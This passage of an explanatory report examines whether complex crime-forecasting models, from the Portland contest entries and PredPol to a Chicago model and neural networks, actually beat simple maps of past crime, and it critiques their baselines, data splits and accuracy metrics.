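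### A checklist for readers

- Would the forecaster have had all the input data on the forecast date, in the version that the study used?
- Did the researchers tune a smoothed baseline on the same earlier data as the model?
- How many separate weeks or months does the test cover, ignoring the number of cells?
- For a map, how many crimes did it catch, and how many of those did the baseline's map miss?
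- Does the paper give an interval for the difference in error, with all cells from the same week kept together?
- How many models, grids and settings did the researchers try, and had they seen the test period when they chose?
- Did police act on the forecasts during the test, or record more crime because of them?

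## Do sophisticated models beat simple maps at finding hot spots?

Complex models clearly beat a map of last week's crimes, but their advantage shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when the simple map uses a longer record, weights it sensibly and covers a common type of crime. The main evidence comes from the Portland contest, a field trial in Los Angeles and Kent, and tests in Malmö and Newark.

### The 2017 contest in Portland

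The National Institute of Justice offered $1.2 million in prizes for its Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge. It gave entrants records of 958,499 calls to the Portland police over five years and asked for maps forecasting burglary, vehicle theft, street crime (from disturbances to armed robbery) and all calls together. Each category had forecast windows of one week, two weeks, one month, two months and three months, all starting on 1 March 2017. Each of the resulting 20 maps was eligible for one prize on PAI and another on PEI. Five students, 42 small teams and 15 large businesses competed in separate divisions.

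Entrants had to submit their forecasts by 28 February, before the forecast period began, so the contest was a prospective test. Researchers who rerun it later, as Rotaru and colleagues did, already have access to the outcomes.

The four types differed enormously in volume. The first week brought 20 burglaries, 71 vehicle thefts, 629 street crimes and 3,876 calls in total.

### A tuned model against a standard heat map

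Flaxman and colleagues won nine prizes in the large-business division. Their model included the weighted heat maps (KDEs) described in the section on smoothing and a Gaussian process, a flexible surface that can fit patterns in space and time that the heat maps miss.

After the contest, they compared the model with a heat map of a single past period, made with commonly used settings. The model had the higher PEI in 90 percent of the comparisons, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where a perfect map scores 1. The gains were largest for rare crimes and short windows, where the simple map's hot spots sometimes contained no burglaries or vehicle thefts.

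Most of that gain didn't depend on the Gaussian process. When Flaxman and colleagues compared the full model with a version that lacked it, the full model won 75 percent of the comparisons, but by only 0.05 on average. The other 0.11 came from using several heat maps and from tuning the settings and the grid. An analyst could get much of that using only weighted averages of past crime.

The simple map was also at a disadvantage because its settings were fixed, while the researchers searched a very large number of settings for the model. For street crime and vehicle theft over two months, that search selected a single heat map to use with the Gaussian process.

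The burglary results are mixed. The model's burglary maps won prizes for the one-week and two-week forecasts, when Portland had 20 and 41 burglaries. The simple map beat the model over two and three months, when there were 175 and 268. Flaxman and colleagues point out that they tuned the model's two- and three-month maps with a different search method, which may have worked less well. Chance may also explain the results, particularly for the short windows.

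Forecasts of common calls had little room for improvement. The best one-week map of all calls, from any team, had a PEI of nearly 0.9. Many of the errors in the one-month map by Flaxman and colleagues involved choices between cells with similar numbers of calls. For example, they left out a cell that had 44 calls and wrongly flagged one that had 39.

### Which past crimes mattered most

Mohler and Porter won nine of the 20 PAI prizes in the same division. One of their two models was the regression described in the section on smoothing. For burglary and vehicle theft, it relied mainly on averages over long periods. The other was a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. It used counts from five past periods in each cell.

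The table shows how much each period contributed to the random forest's forecasts, with the most important period in each row set to 100. The first three rows use past counts of the same crime. The last row uses past calls of all other types, which make up most calls.

| Forecast | 0–2 months before | 3–5 months before | 6–14 months before | Over 14 months before | Earlier springs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
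| Street crime | 50 | 55 | 100 | 85 | 62 |
| Burglary | 25 | 45 | 91 | 100 | 42 |
| Vehicle theft | 26 | 52 | 53 | 100 | 85 |
| All calls | 61 | 82 | 100 | 89 | 78 |

The latest months mattered least in every row. One reason is that the older periods are longer, so their counts are less noisy. But the period from three to five months before appears to be as long as the latest one, and it also mattered more. Importance scores are only a rough guide, because the same cells tend to be busy in every period and the forest can use one count in place of another. Still, there is no sign in them that the latest crimes were especially informative.

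The forest's burglary forecasts depended mostly on other, more numerous kinds of call. Among calls more than 14 months old, those outside the three named types were over five times as important as burglaries.

Mohler and Porter also used software to select the grid's angle, position and cell shape. Compared with a fixed grid, this raised the random forest's PAI from 78.8 to 85.0 for street crime, from 32.6 to 34.9 for vehicle theft and from 59.1 to 61.3 for all calls. For burglary, it rose by a third, from 13.6 to 18.1, but catching eight burglaries instead of six would produce the same ratio.

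For street crime, the grid mattered more than the choice of model. Rotating the grid added 6.2 to the PAI, while the random forest and the regression differed by at most 2.9 in the contest. Flaxman and colleagues found a smaller benefit, with an average PEI gain of 0.029 from rotating the grid and 0.019 from changing the cell's dimensions. A simple count map can use the same grid changes, so these gains are not evidence for a complex model.

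### The simple entries

Lee, O and Eck (2020), in *A Theory-Driven Algorithm for Real-Time Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*, describe a method that runs in an Excel spreadsheet. It first finds places that are consistently hot spots, then uses crime counts from the periods just before the forecast month to detect a temporary rise in risk. The Hawkes model behind PredPol also combines a lasting level of risk with a recent increase, but the spreadsheet lets an analyst see every step.

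Lee and colleagues report high accuracy and efficiency for monthly forecasts in both Portland and Cincinnati, and argue that researchers should reconsider earlier forecasting models. They left shorter horizons to future work in their 2017 report to the institute, so their results don't show whether a simple map can forecast next week's crime.

The other simple entry has scores that can be compared directly. Bogucki, Milczek and Miziuła, in *A simple crime hotspot forecasting algorithm*, describe the method that the company CodiLime entered in the large-business division. It gives every past call a weight, adds up the weights in each cell and flags the cells with the highest totals. The weight is

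e^(−A · age in days) × (1 + B · s)

where s is 1 if the call came on one of the same days of the year as the forecast window, and 0 otherwise. The method also places eight fainter copies of each call around it, so that a call near the edge of a cell adds something to the next cell. Apart from the seasonal boost and this slight blurring, it is exponential smoothing applied to each cell.

Because the method runs quickly, Bogucki and colleagues could try a huge number of grids and settings. They tossed a coin to decide whether to optimize each map for PAI or PEI. Their maps came first across all three divisions in the seven categories with the most calls. The table compares their PAI for all calls with the PAI of the better of Mohler and Porter's two models.

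| Window | Weighted counts | Mohler and Porter |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 62.4 | 59.5 |
| One month | 61.4 | 59.4 |
| Three months | 60.5 | 58.8 |

If both maps flagged the same total area, the weighted counts caught about 19 more of the 3,876 calls in the first week and about 160 more of the 55,744 over three months. The one-week gap could easily be luck. The weighted counts did at least as well as a random forest, even though they have four settings and use no statistical model.

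The weighted counts also beat Flaxman and colleagues directly on PEI, the score that team had tuned all its maps for. They did so for all calls over two weeks (scoring 0.957) and two months (0.989), and for street crime over two months (0.940) and three months (0.967). Flaxman and colleagues won the PEI prizes for all calls over one week, one month and three months, but CodiLime had aimed its maps at PAI in those categories.

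The entrants in these comparisons forecast the same calls in the same city under the same rules, but each used its own grid. Bogucki and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their success came from the simple method, the search for a good grid or both.

They also won the large-business prize for burglary over three months, which they attribute to luck because 268 burglaries were too few for any model to predict credibly. They apply the same judgement to burglary over shorter periods and to vehicle theft over a month or less. If they are right, many of the prizes for rare crimes, including those won by complex models, are weak evidence of which method is better.

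### Last week's map in a field trial

Mohler and colleagues directly tested a map of last week's crimes in their trials of the PredPol algorithm. In tests where officers didn't receive the maps being scored, the algorithm and a police crime analyst each chose 20 boxes, 150 metres wide, for every 12-hour shift. The researchers later added two simple maps, one ranking boxes by the number of crimes in the past seven days and the other by the number in the past three.

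The table shows the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes. Maidstone and Sevenoaks are police divisions in Kent, England, and Southwest is a division of the Los Angeles police.

| Division | Algorithm | Analyst | Past 7 days | Past 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Sevenoaks | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Southwest | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.8% |

The algorithm predicted between 1.6 and 2 times the share of crime that the seven-day map did. The counts are small (in Maidstone, 60 crimes compared with 38, out of 615), and in Southwest the algorithm's figure comes from different days than the map's. But the gap was large in all three divisions. The seven-day map also beat the three-day map in each division.

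A week of data is too little to rank places this small. Maidstone had roughly 75 crimes a week and more than 17,000 boxes, so most boxes with any crime probably had exactly one. Picking 20 boxes from the seven-day map therefore meant choosing among many tied boxes.

The algorithm used a year of data, and its advantage seems to come largely from that longer history. In Southwest, 97 percent of its boxes were the same the next day and 62 percent were the same after 30 days, compared with 27 percent and 3 percent of the analyst's boxes. A plain map of the past year's counts would also have been stable.

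None of the analysts correctly predicted significantly more crime than the simple seven-day map. Those in Los Angeles spent 1.5 to 2 hours a day on the task and worked mainly from seven-day crime maps. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours and concentrated on where known offenders lived and spent time.

In Los Angeles, officers also patrolled the boxes, using either the algorithm's map or an analyst's, chosen at random each day. On the algorithm's days, an extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. Mohler and colleagues convert this to a 7.4 percent reduction at average patrol levels. On the analysts' days, the estimated reduction was about half as large and not statistically significant.

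However, the difference between the two estimates (0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.7) isn't significant either. The researchers also randomised the maps but not the amount of patrol. Officers visited the boxes when they had time to spare, so quiet days may have produced both more patrol and less crime. The accuracy results are therefore stronger evidence than the crime reduction. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol and three others sat on its advisory board, and they disclosed these ties.

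### A year of counts in Malmö

The field trial did not include a yearly count, but a study of the Swedish city of Malmö did, over a longer forecast horizon. In *Exploring Violent and Property Crime Geographically*, Camacho Doyle, Gerell and Andershed (2021) divided the city into 16,737 cells of 100 by 100 metres and compared how well simple counts of past crime and a KDE forecast where crime would occur in 2017. Both maps used the same grid and, for most crimes, flagged the same number of cells.

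The table gives the average PAI over nine choices of past data, from single years to all five years from 2012 to 2016.

| Crime | Reported in 2017 | Simple count | KDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle theft | 4,458 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| Property damage | 3,623 | 38.8 | 34.4 |
| Theft | 3,537 | 43.6 | 41.3 |
| Assault | 882 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Residential burglary | 736 | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| Robbery | 196 | 35.9 | 37.1 |
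| Arson | 109 | 36.8 | 37.2 |

Simple counts matched or beat the KDE for most of the common crimes. The KDE did slightly better for the three rarest, as expected if borrowing data from neighbouring cells helps most when counts are small. Of these gaps, only the one for burglary exceeded 5 percent, and it probably amounts to fewer than ten burglaries a year.

However, the two methods were almost the same, because Camacho Doyle and colleagues gave the KDE a bandwidth of 100 metres, the width of a cell, which makes it rank cells much as a simple count does. They chose that bandwidth by testing several on violent crime in 2017, the year they were forecasting, so the KDE had an unfair advantage and still didn't do better overall. With a bandwidth of 500 metres, its PAI was about 12 lower. The test therefore shows that heavy blurring makes forecasts worse when the data cover a year or more, but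 it doesn't show how counts compare with a more complex model.

Counts from 2016 alone had a PAI of 50.6, compared with 39.6 for counts from all five years. The older data may have gone out of date, but part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose hot spots. They flagged the cells that together held about 30 percent of past crime. In a single year, chance makes some cells look worse than they are, so fewer cells reach 30 percent, and the smaller flagged area tends to raise the PAI.

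Cells chosen by their 2016 counts contained 22 percent of violent crimes in 0.3 percent of the area. Cells chosen at random from those with at least one past violent crime, a reference like the one Adepeju and colleagues used, would have contained about 8 percent.

### The Newark benchmark

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana compared eight methods in Newark, New Jersey, using data from 2020 to 2023. They divided the city into cells 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) on a side and predicted whether a given crime would occur in each cell in a given month. An explainable boosting machine, which fits a separate curve for each input and adds the curves together, performed best for every crime. Its inputs included past crime, census data, local businesses and the weather.

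The table gives each method's AUC.

| Crime | Cell-months with a crime | Six-month average | Average, KDE and census tract | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 4.2% | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Burglary | 4.9% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Theft | 7.5% | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Assault and homicide | 9.2% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Vehicle theft | 23.2% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The six-month average did almost as well as the best model for vehicle theft but much worse for the other crimes. Six months is too short a record for rare events. A cell that has an assault in one month out of ten will go six months without one about half the time. Its average is then zero, the same as for a cell that never has assaults.

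The second baseline, labelled "KDE" in the paper, is a regression on the six-month average, a KDE of past crime and a separate level for each census tract. For assault and homicide, the fitted weight on the KDE was slightly negative, so a higher KDE score lowered the forecast. Most of the jump from 0.64 to 0.80 therefore probably came from the tract levels, which work like long-run averages for larger areas. (The text describes the six-month average as including tract levels too, but the published coefficients show none.) The benchmark did not include each cell's own average over the whole training record, a natural competitor.

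The data split is a larger problem. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana used 80 percent of the cell-months for training and 20 percent for testing, but don't say whether they divided them by date. The sizes of the two sets, 31,565 and 7,891 cell-months, suggest that they didn't. These numbers have no common factor, so the sets can't both consist of whole months for the same cells. The share of cell-months with a crime was also nearly the same in both sets, as it would be after a random split.

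With a random split, a model can be trained on a cell's June and August data and then tested on its July data. This leakage would help the tract levels and the more flexible models more than the six-month average. The AUCs are therefore better evidence of how well each method fills in missing months than of how well it forecasts.

Even at face value, the results favor complex models only modestly. When each method flagged 10 percent of cell-months for assault and homicide, the best model caught 39 percent of the crimes, the second baseline 32 percent and the six-month average 19 percent. A regression limited to ten inputs had an AUC of 0.84, so most of the gain over the second baseline didn't require a large model.

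Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana also review two earlier comparisons. Wheeler and Steenbeek (2021) found that a random forest had a higher PAI than either a KDE or risk terrain modelling, which predicts crime from nearby features such as shops and bars. Rummens and Hardyns (2020) found that a model combining a regression and a neural network nearly always beat both a near-repeat method and risk terrain modelling. But the combined model identified only 30 percent of the places and times with a crime, and only 27 percent of its predictions of crime were correct.

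### Crime type, horizon and cell size

**Crime type.** For common crimes, a weighted count of past incidents is very hard to beat. Complex models have more room to improve forecasts of rare crimes, because they can use data from other places and other kinds of call. Burglary was the hardest type to forecast in both Portland and Malmö. In Portland, the better of Mohler and Porter's maps for each type covered 0.17 percent of the city and caught 15 percent of street crime, 7 percent of vehicle thefts and 3 percent of burglaries over three months.

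Amstat News (2018) suggests that street crime and vehicle theft are easier to forecast because they are more likely to recur at or near the same place. For vehicle theft, lasting differences between places may be the better explanation, since both of Mohler and Porter's models relied most on old thefts. Flaxman and colleagues leave open whether rare crimes are inherently unpredictable or models just need more data. They note that longer forecast windows barely improved even the best burglary scores in the contest, which may point to a limit on how predictable burglary is.

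The field trial suggests that a long record predicts crime in the next shift better than last week's crimes do. For common crimes, the ranking of places hardly changes between one-week and three-month forecasts. Mohler and Porter's PAI for street crime was 92.8 over one week and 87.0 over three months, and for all calls it was 59.5 and 58.8. If their accuracy had depended mainly on the latest incidents, it should have dropped much more over the longer period. The largest gains from complex models came over short windows, but mostly for rare crimes, where one or two incidents can decide the result.

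Smaller cells need a longer record or data from neighbouring cells, but they can raise the score without any change in method. In Malmö, the PAI for violent crime was 67 with cells 100 metres wide and 237 with cells 50 metres wide. In Portland, Bogucki and colleagues found that many small hot spots gave the best PAI, while a few large ones gave the best PEI. Comparing PAIs from different studies therefore can't establish that one study's model beats another's simple map. A decisive test would run the contest's complex models and the weighted counts on the same fixed grid, which Bogucki and colleagues had no opportunity to do.

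## What do headline accuracy figures show without a naive baseline?

If a place has crime on 7 percent of days, a forecaster who predicts no crime every day will be 93 percent accurate. A forecast can also be wrong more than 99 times in 100 and still pick places several times riskier than average. These problems make it hard to interpret two well-known results, from Chicago and from Plainfield, New Jersey, and many recent tests of neural networks.

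### The "90 percent accurate" Chicago model

*Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts crime in Chicago about a week ahead. The team published a revised version in a journal in 2022, and the model became known as "90 percent accurate".

The researchers divided the city into tiles about 1,000 feet across and recorded whether each tile had a violent crime, and whether it had a property crime, on each day. For each pair of tiles and each delay of up to 60 days, they fitted a small model that estimates the chance of a crime in one tile from the history of the other. Of up to 2.6 billion possible models, about 62 million proved useful, and a standard machine-learning method combines these into a forecast for each tile. The researchers trained the system on data from 2014 to 2016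 and tested it on data from 2017.

The 90 percent is the model's mean AUC, not its accuracy. AUC here measures how well the model ranks days with a crime above days without one. It was 0.90 for violent and property crime together and 0.87 for each separately.

The 2022 article also reports accuracy, the share of yes-or-no answers that were correct. For property crime in Chicago it was 93 percent, but the tiles had a daily event rate of 7.0 percent, so always answering "no crime" would also score 93 percent. The table makes the same comparison for all seven cities in the article's accuracy table. (Atlanta's rate is for two-day periods.)

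| City | Event rate, property crime | Reported accuracy | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 7.0% | 93% | 93% |
| Detroit | 3.3% | 86% | 97% |
| Atlanta | 4.5% | 84% | 95% |
| Los Angeles | 5.5% | 83% | 95% |
| Austin | 6.2% | 82% | 94% |
| Philadelphia | 9.0% | 81% | 91% |
| San Francisco | 12.8% | 80% | 87% |

In six cities, the model appears to do worse than always answering "no". But the article defines accuracy as the best value over all alarm thresholds, including one at which the model raises no alarms, so the model can't score below the always-no answer. The researchers may therefore have used a different event rate in the calculation, perhaps one that counts crimes a day early or late. If they did, always answering "no" would score about 80 percent in Chicago, and the model's 93 percent would be a real improvement. In Los Angeles, it would score about 84 percent, slightly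 more than the model. Including the always-no accuracy, calculated in the same way, would have shown whether the model does better.

The article's other figures give a better idea of how the model would work in practice. At the threshold where it caught 80 percent of days with property crime in Chicago, it also raised alarms on 32 percent of days without any. Out of 1,000 tile-days, 70 would have a crime. The model would catch 56 of them and raise 298 false alarms, so about one alarm in six would be correct, compared with about one in 14 if alarms were placed at random.

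Li and colleagues also compare their model with an earlier earthquake-style model. Theirs predicted 78 percent of crimes with a false positive rate of at most 20 percent, while the earlier one predicted 10 percent or less. The earlier model's figure matches the PredPol field trials, in which the algorithm flagged only 20 small boxes per shift, about 0.1 percent of the area in Maidstone. A model that flags a fifth or more of its tiles should predict far more crime, whether or not it forecasts better.

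### Is an AUC of 0.87 high for a single tile?

A forecast that is the same every day, such as always "no", ranks all days equally, so its AUC is 0.5 however rare crime is.

The researchers also calculated the AUC separately for each tile and averaged the results, which avoids the pooling problem described in the section on noisy counts. In Newark, a model could raise its AUC by learning which cells always have a lot of crime, but the Chicago test required the much harder task of distinguishing a tile's days with crime from its days without. A plain historical average would score only 0.5 on that test.

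The test left out tiles with a crime on fewer than 5 percent of days. The remaining 2,205 tiles cover about a third of Chicago, so the results don't apply to the quieter two-thirds. The exclusion doesn't inflate the AUC for those 2,205 tiles.

An AUC of 0.87 within a tile is surprisingly high given how weakly crime on one day predicts crime on another. Suppose a forecaster knew the seasonal pattern exactly, and the risk at the summer peak was 52 percent above the winter low, as Santitissadeekorn found for property crime in larger areas of Chicago. If nothing else changed the risk, the forecaster's AUC would be only about 0.54. Assuming that daily risk follows a gamma distribution, an AUC of 0.87 would require the risk in a typical tile to have a standard deviation nearly twice its mean, and the forecaster would have to know each day's risk exactly. Nightlife and weekly routines cause some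 variation, but probably not that much.

The timing rule may be part of the explanation. The researchers counted a predicted crime as correct if one occurred on the predicted day, the day before or the day after. In a tile with a crime on 7 percent of days, any three-day window has about a 20 percent chance of including at least one crime.

The effect of this rule depends on how the researchers treated days without an alarm. If a crime on a neighbouring day also makes a "no" answer wrong, guessing still has an AUC of 0.5. But suppose a "no" answer is wrong only when a crime occurs on that exact day. A forecaster who tosses a coin for each of 1,000 days then gets these results:

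| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 days with an alarm | 98 | 402 |
| 500 days without an alarm | 465 | 35 |

The coin appears to catch 98 of 133 crimes, or 74 percent, with a false positive rate of only 46 percent. Across all thresholds, random guessing would have an AUC of about 0.69. The model's 0.87 would still be well ahead, but less impressive than it looks.

The researchers included four of what they call naive baselines, autoregressive models that forecast each tile from its own recent past. The article reports that these models performed poorly. If the researchers scored them with the same timing rule, the poor results suggest that guessing would score below 0.69.

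However, these baselines were weak. They forecast each change from the previous 5 or 10, so they used at most 12 days of history. If a tile has a crime on 7 percent of days, about 42 percent of 12-day periods contain no crime. None of the four baselines was exponential smoothing, because they all lacked the necessary term for past forecast errors. The article also doesn't report results for persistence or for an average adjusted for season and weekday. The adjusted average is the most important omission because it is the simplest forecast that could score above 0.5 within a tile.

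### The Portland contest, five years later

The 2022 article also reports that the model beat the winning entries of the 2017 Portland contest in 119 of 120 categories. The 120 categories appear to be the 40 prizes in each of the contest's three divisions.

The contest winners are a much stronger baseline than the autoregressive models. Several of the best entries were Bogucki and colleagues' weighted counts. If the comparison was fair, the Chicago team's model beat a well-tuned simple map.

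But unlike the contest's entrants, the researchers already had the outcomes, and their model may also have used newer data. The article reports a nine-day forecast horizon for the model in Portland. If the researchers moved the forecast forward through the test period, a forecast for late May could use calls from early May, which no entrant had.

The PEI scores, which compare each map with a perfect one, also need an explanation because they were mostly above 0.97 in the other seven cities, even for a single week. A perfect map captures crimes that fall in particular cells by chance, which no forecaster can predict. Such high scores are plausible if a map flags enough area to include almost all crime, or if the scores use a different definition. The article defines the PEI relative to the best PAI that "the same algorithm" could achieve, while the contest used the best PAI that any map could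 achieve.

A convincing test would freeze the model and compare it with the weighted counts over a new period.

### Under half a percent in Plainfield

The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, published the opposite headline. Its *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for the Plainfield police between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime, a success rate of less than half a percent.

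The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) describes a test of software that issued 80 predictions a day, each for a type of crime, a box of about 500 by 500 feet and a shift of almost 12 hours. A prediction counted as correct only if the police recorded a crime of that type, in that place, during that shift. The reporters enlarged the boxes to 600 by 600 feet to allow for errors in location. They left out the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the box, in case the visit prevented a crime.

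Geolitica did not respond to the findings. SoundThinking, which was taking over parts of Geolitica's business, said it had not bought the source code for the prediction model. Plainfield police officials said they had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols, and that any visits to the boxes were coincidences. This makes the test unusually clean, because the forecasts hardly affected the outcomes.

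The success rate was bound to be low because Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period. If each had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been 1.4 percent. The limit is slightly higher because some crimes matched more than one prediction. Even a forecaster who knew the future would have had a very low success rate if required to make 80 predictions a day.

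The figure matters to an officer, who would have to visit more than 200 boxes to expect one predicted crime. But judging whether the software chose its boxes well also requires an estimate of what simpler rules would have scored with the same number of boxes.

#### Estimating the missing baselines

If Plainfield covers six square miles, or about 465 boxes of 600 by 600 feet, and half of each day's boxes were active at any time, then about 10 boxes were active for robbery and aggravated assault, which the software treated as one type, and about 17 for burglary. Boxes placed at random without overlapping would cover about 2 percent of the town for robbery and assault and 4 percent for burglary, and would contain the same shares of those crimes.

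Estimating the score of last week's map also requires knowing how concentrated crime is. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported crime over 14 years occurred on 4.5 percent of blocks. This estimate assumes the same concentration across Plainfield's boxes, with risk spread evenly among the busy boxes and evenly among the rest. Plainfield had only about three crimes of each type a week, so last week's map would flag about three boxes based on those crimes and fill the remaining places at random. An ideal long-run map would flag only busy boxes.

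| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Caught by Geolitica | 20 | 8 |
| Caught by random boxes (estimate) | 3 | 4 |
| Caught by last week's map (estimate) | 8 | 8 |
| Caught by an ideal long-run map (estimate) | 32 | 47 |

For robbery and assault, Geolitica caught about seven times as many crimes as random boxes would have, and more than twice as many as last week's map. For burglary, it did no better than last week's map. Even its advantage over random boxes for burglary could be luck, since random boxes would catch eight or more burglaries about 6 percent of the time.

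The Markup concluded that the software was only slightly better than picking places on a map at random. That conclusion is reasonable for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault unless the assumptions here are badly wrong.

The long-run estimates are probably too high because analysts don't know exactly which boxes are busiest, burglary is usually more spread out than other crime, and each box contains several blocks, which lowers the concentration of crime. Still, a simple map of the previous few years could have matched or beaten the software. Real crime locations from before February 2018 would allow a proper test.

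The software behaved much like a fixed map. The Markup's *Plainfield, N.J*, a data sheet from an earlier investigation, shows that one block received predictions on 98 percent of days. The most heavily flagged 500-by-500-foot squares received up to 1,240 predictions in about ten months, or roughly four a day.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a match. When the reporters counted a crime of any type, 18 percent of the predictions were correct. On the same assumptions, a random box would have had some reported crime in about 1 percent of shifts. So the software found places with more reported crime, but it was much worse at predicting when a particular crime would happen there. Officers may already know these places. The Markup cites a 2019 thesis in which the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, a former customer, wrote that many officers believed they could make similar predictions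 from experience.

### Deep learning without a simple map

Recent studies of neural networks usually include some baselines but often omit the ones that would be hardest to beat. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* predicts whether a cell of 0.077 square miles will have a crime in the next 12 hours. It covers Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, and combines crime records with census data and mobile phone data on visits to shops, restaurants and other places. Its main model, a ConvLSTM, is a neural network originally designed to forecast rain from sequences of radar images.

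In every city, the network flagged more than 65 percent of the cells that had a crime, but fewer than 10 percent of its alarms were correct. On average, only 1 percent of Chicago's cells had a crime in any half-day, so about 1 percent of random alarms there would be correct. Fewer than 8 percent of the network's alarms in Chicago were correct, so it may have been several times better than guessing.

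At that precision, the network had to flag at least 8 percent of Chicago's cells to catch 65 percent of those with crime. That is a large area for a hot-spot map. A map of long-run averages might catch a similar share, but the study didn't test one.

The study compares the network with three other models:

- **Logistic regression** had similar precision but caught fewer than 30 percent of the cells with crime.
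- **A random forest** also caught fewer than 30 percent and usually had the lowest precision.
- **A standard LSTM**, a neural network that handles sequences but not maps, caught nearly as many as the ConvLSTM, with slightly lower precision.

Each model flagged a cell when it estimated the chance of crime there at more than 50 percent, so the models flagged different numbers of cells. The ConvLSTM must have flagged more than twice as many as logistic regression. Precision usually falls as a model flags more cells, but the ConvLSTM matched the regression's precision, which suggests that it is the better model.

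The study did not include persistence, a historical average or a kernel density map. The researchers left out self-exciting models, the family behind PredPol, because they thought a fair comparison would require adding components to their network.

A historical average would have been especially useful because the models saw at most 14 days of past crime in the main tests. A cell with a 1 percent chance of crime per half-day has about a three-quarters chance of having no crime in 14 days. The same problem weakened the six-month average in Newark. The network also trained on randomly placed sections of the city, so it had no direct way to learn that a particular cell always has a lot of crime.

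This may explain why the census data helped. With 14 days of history, adding census data to crime and mobility data raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 4 to 7 percent. Adding mobility data to crime and census data raised it by only about 2 percent. Income and population may have substituted for each cell's long-run crime rate. A model that received last year's crime count might gain much less from either census or mobility data.

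The study also scores the network more leniently, counting an alarm as correct if a neighbouring cell had a crime, which raises precision to about 50 percent. But each alarm now covers up to nine cells, so random alarms in Chicago would be correct about 9 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. The network's advantage over guessing is therefore smaller than the 50 percent figure suggests. The researchers warn that acting on the forecasts could lead police to patrol some areas excessively, and they don't recommend using them for enforcement.

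#### Seven networks compared with one another

*Deep Learning Based Crime Prediction Models* (Utsha, Alif and colleagues, 2024) tested seven neural networks on the same 2019 data from Chicago's 77 community areas. This common test is useful because the networks' developers had used different data and forecast periods. AIST and HAGEN were best at predicting crime counts, and AIST was best at predicting whether a crime would occur.

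The comparison includes no simple forecast, such as persistence or an average. Utsha and colleagues note that the developers had already claimed to beat statistical methods. The earlier baselines they list include ARIMA and support vector regression, a machine-learning method, but not persistence or a historical average.

Simple calculations suggest that this omission hid problems with the scores. The data contain 153,747 crimes of four types, or about 0.23 per type in each area every four hours. If the networks forecast each type separately, always answering "no" would be right at least 80 percent of the time. These are the results for four-hour forecasts, with F1 calculated separately for "crime" and "no crime" and then averaged:

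| Forecast | Share correct | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIST | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Always "no" (estimate) | 0.80 | 0.44 |

(The article's formulas give these two scores each other's names, but the average F1 can't exceed the share correct, so the larger number must be the share correct.)

The best network therefore did about as well as a forecast that never predicts a crime. HAGEN's share of correct predictions was only 0.10. It is more likely that the researchers scored the networks in different ways than that HAGEN was wrong nine times out of ten.

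The errors for daily counts are also hard to believe. Each area averaged about 1.4 crimes of each type per day, so even a forecast based on the true underlying rates would have a root mean squared error of about 1.2 from Poisson noise alone. The reported errors were 0.54 for HAGEN and 0.67 for AIST. HAGEN was designed to predict whether a crime will occur, not how many, so its error may refer to yes-or-no outcomes. In that case, a constant forecast of 0.5 would have a lower error, 0.50.

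The ranking of the seven networks is therefore uncertain, and the study provides no evidence that any of them beats an average of past counts. Running an always-no forecast and a historical average through the same scoring code would have taken little work and made these inconsistencies obvious.
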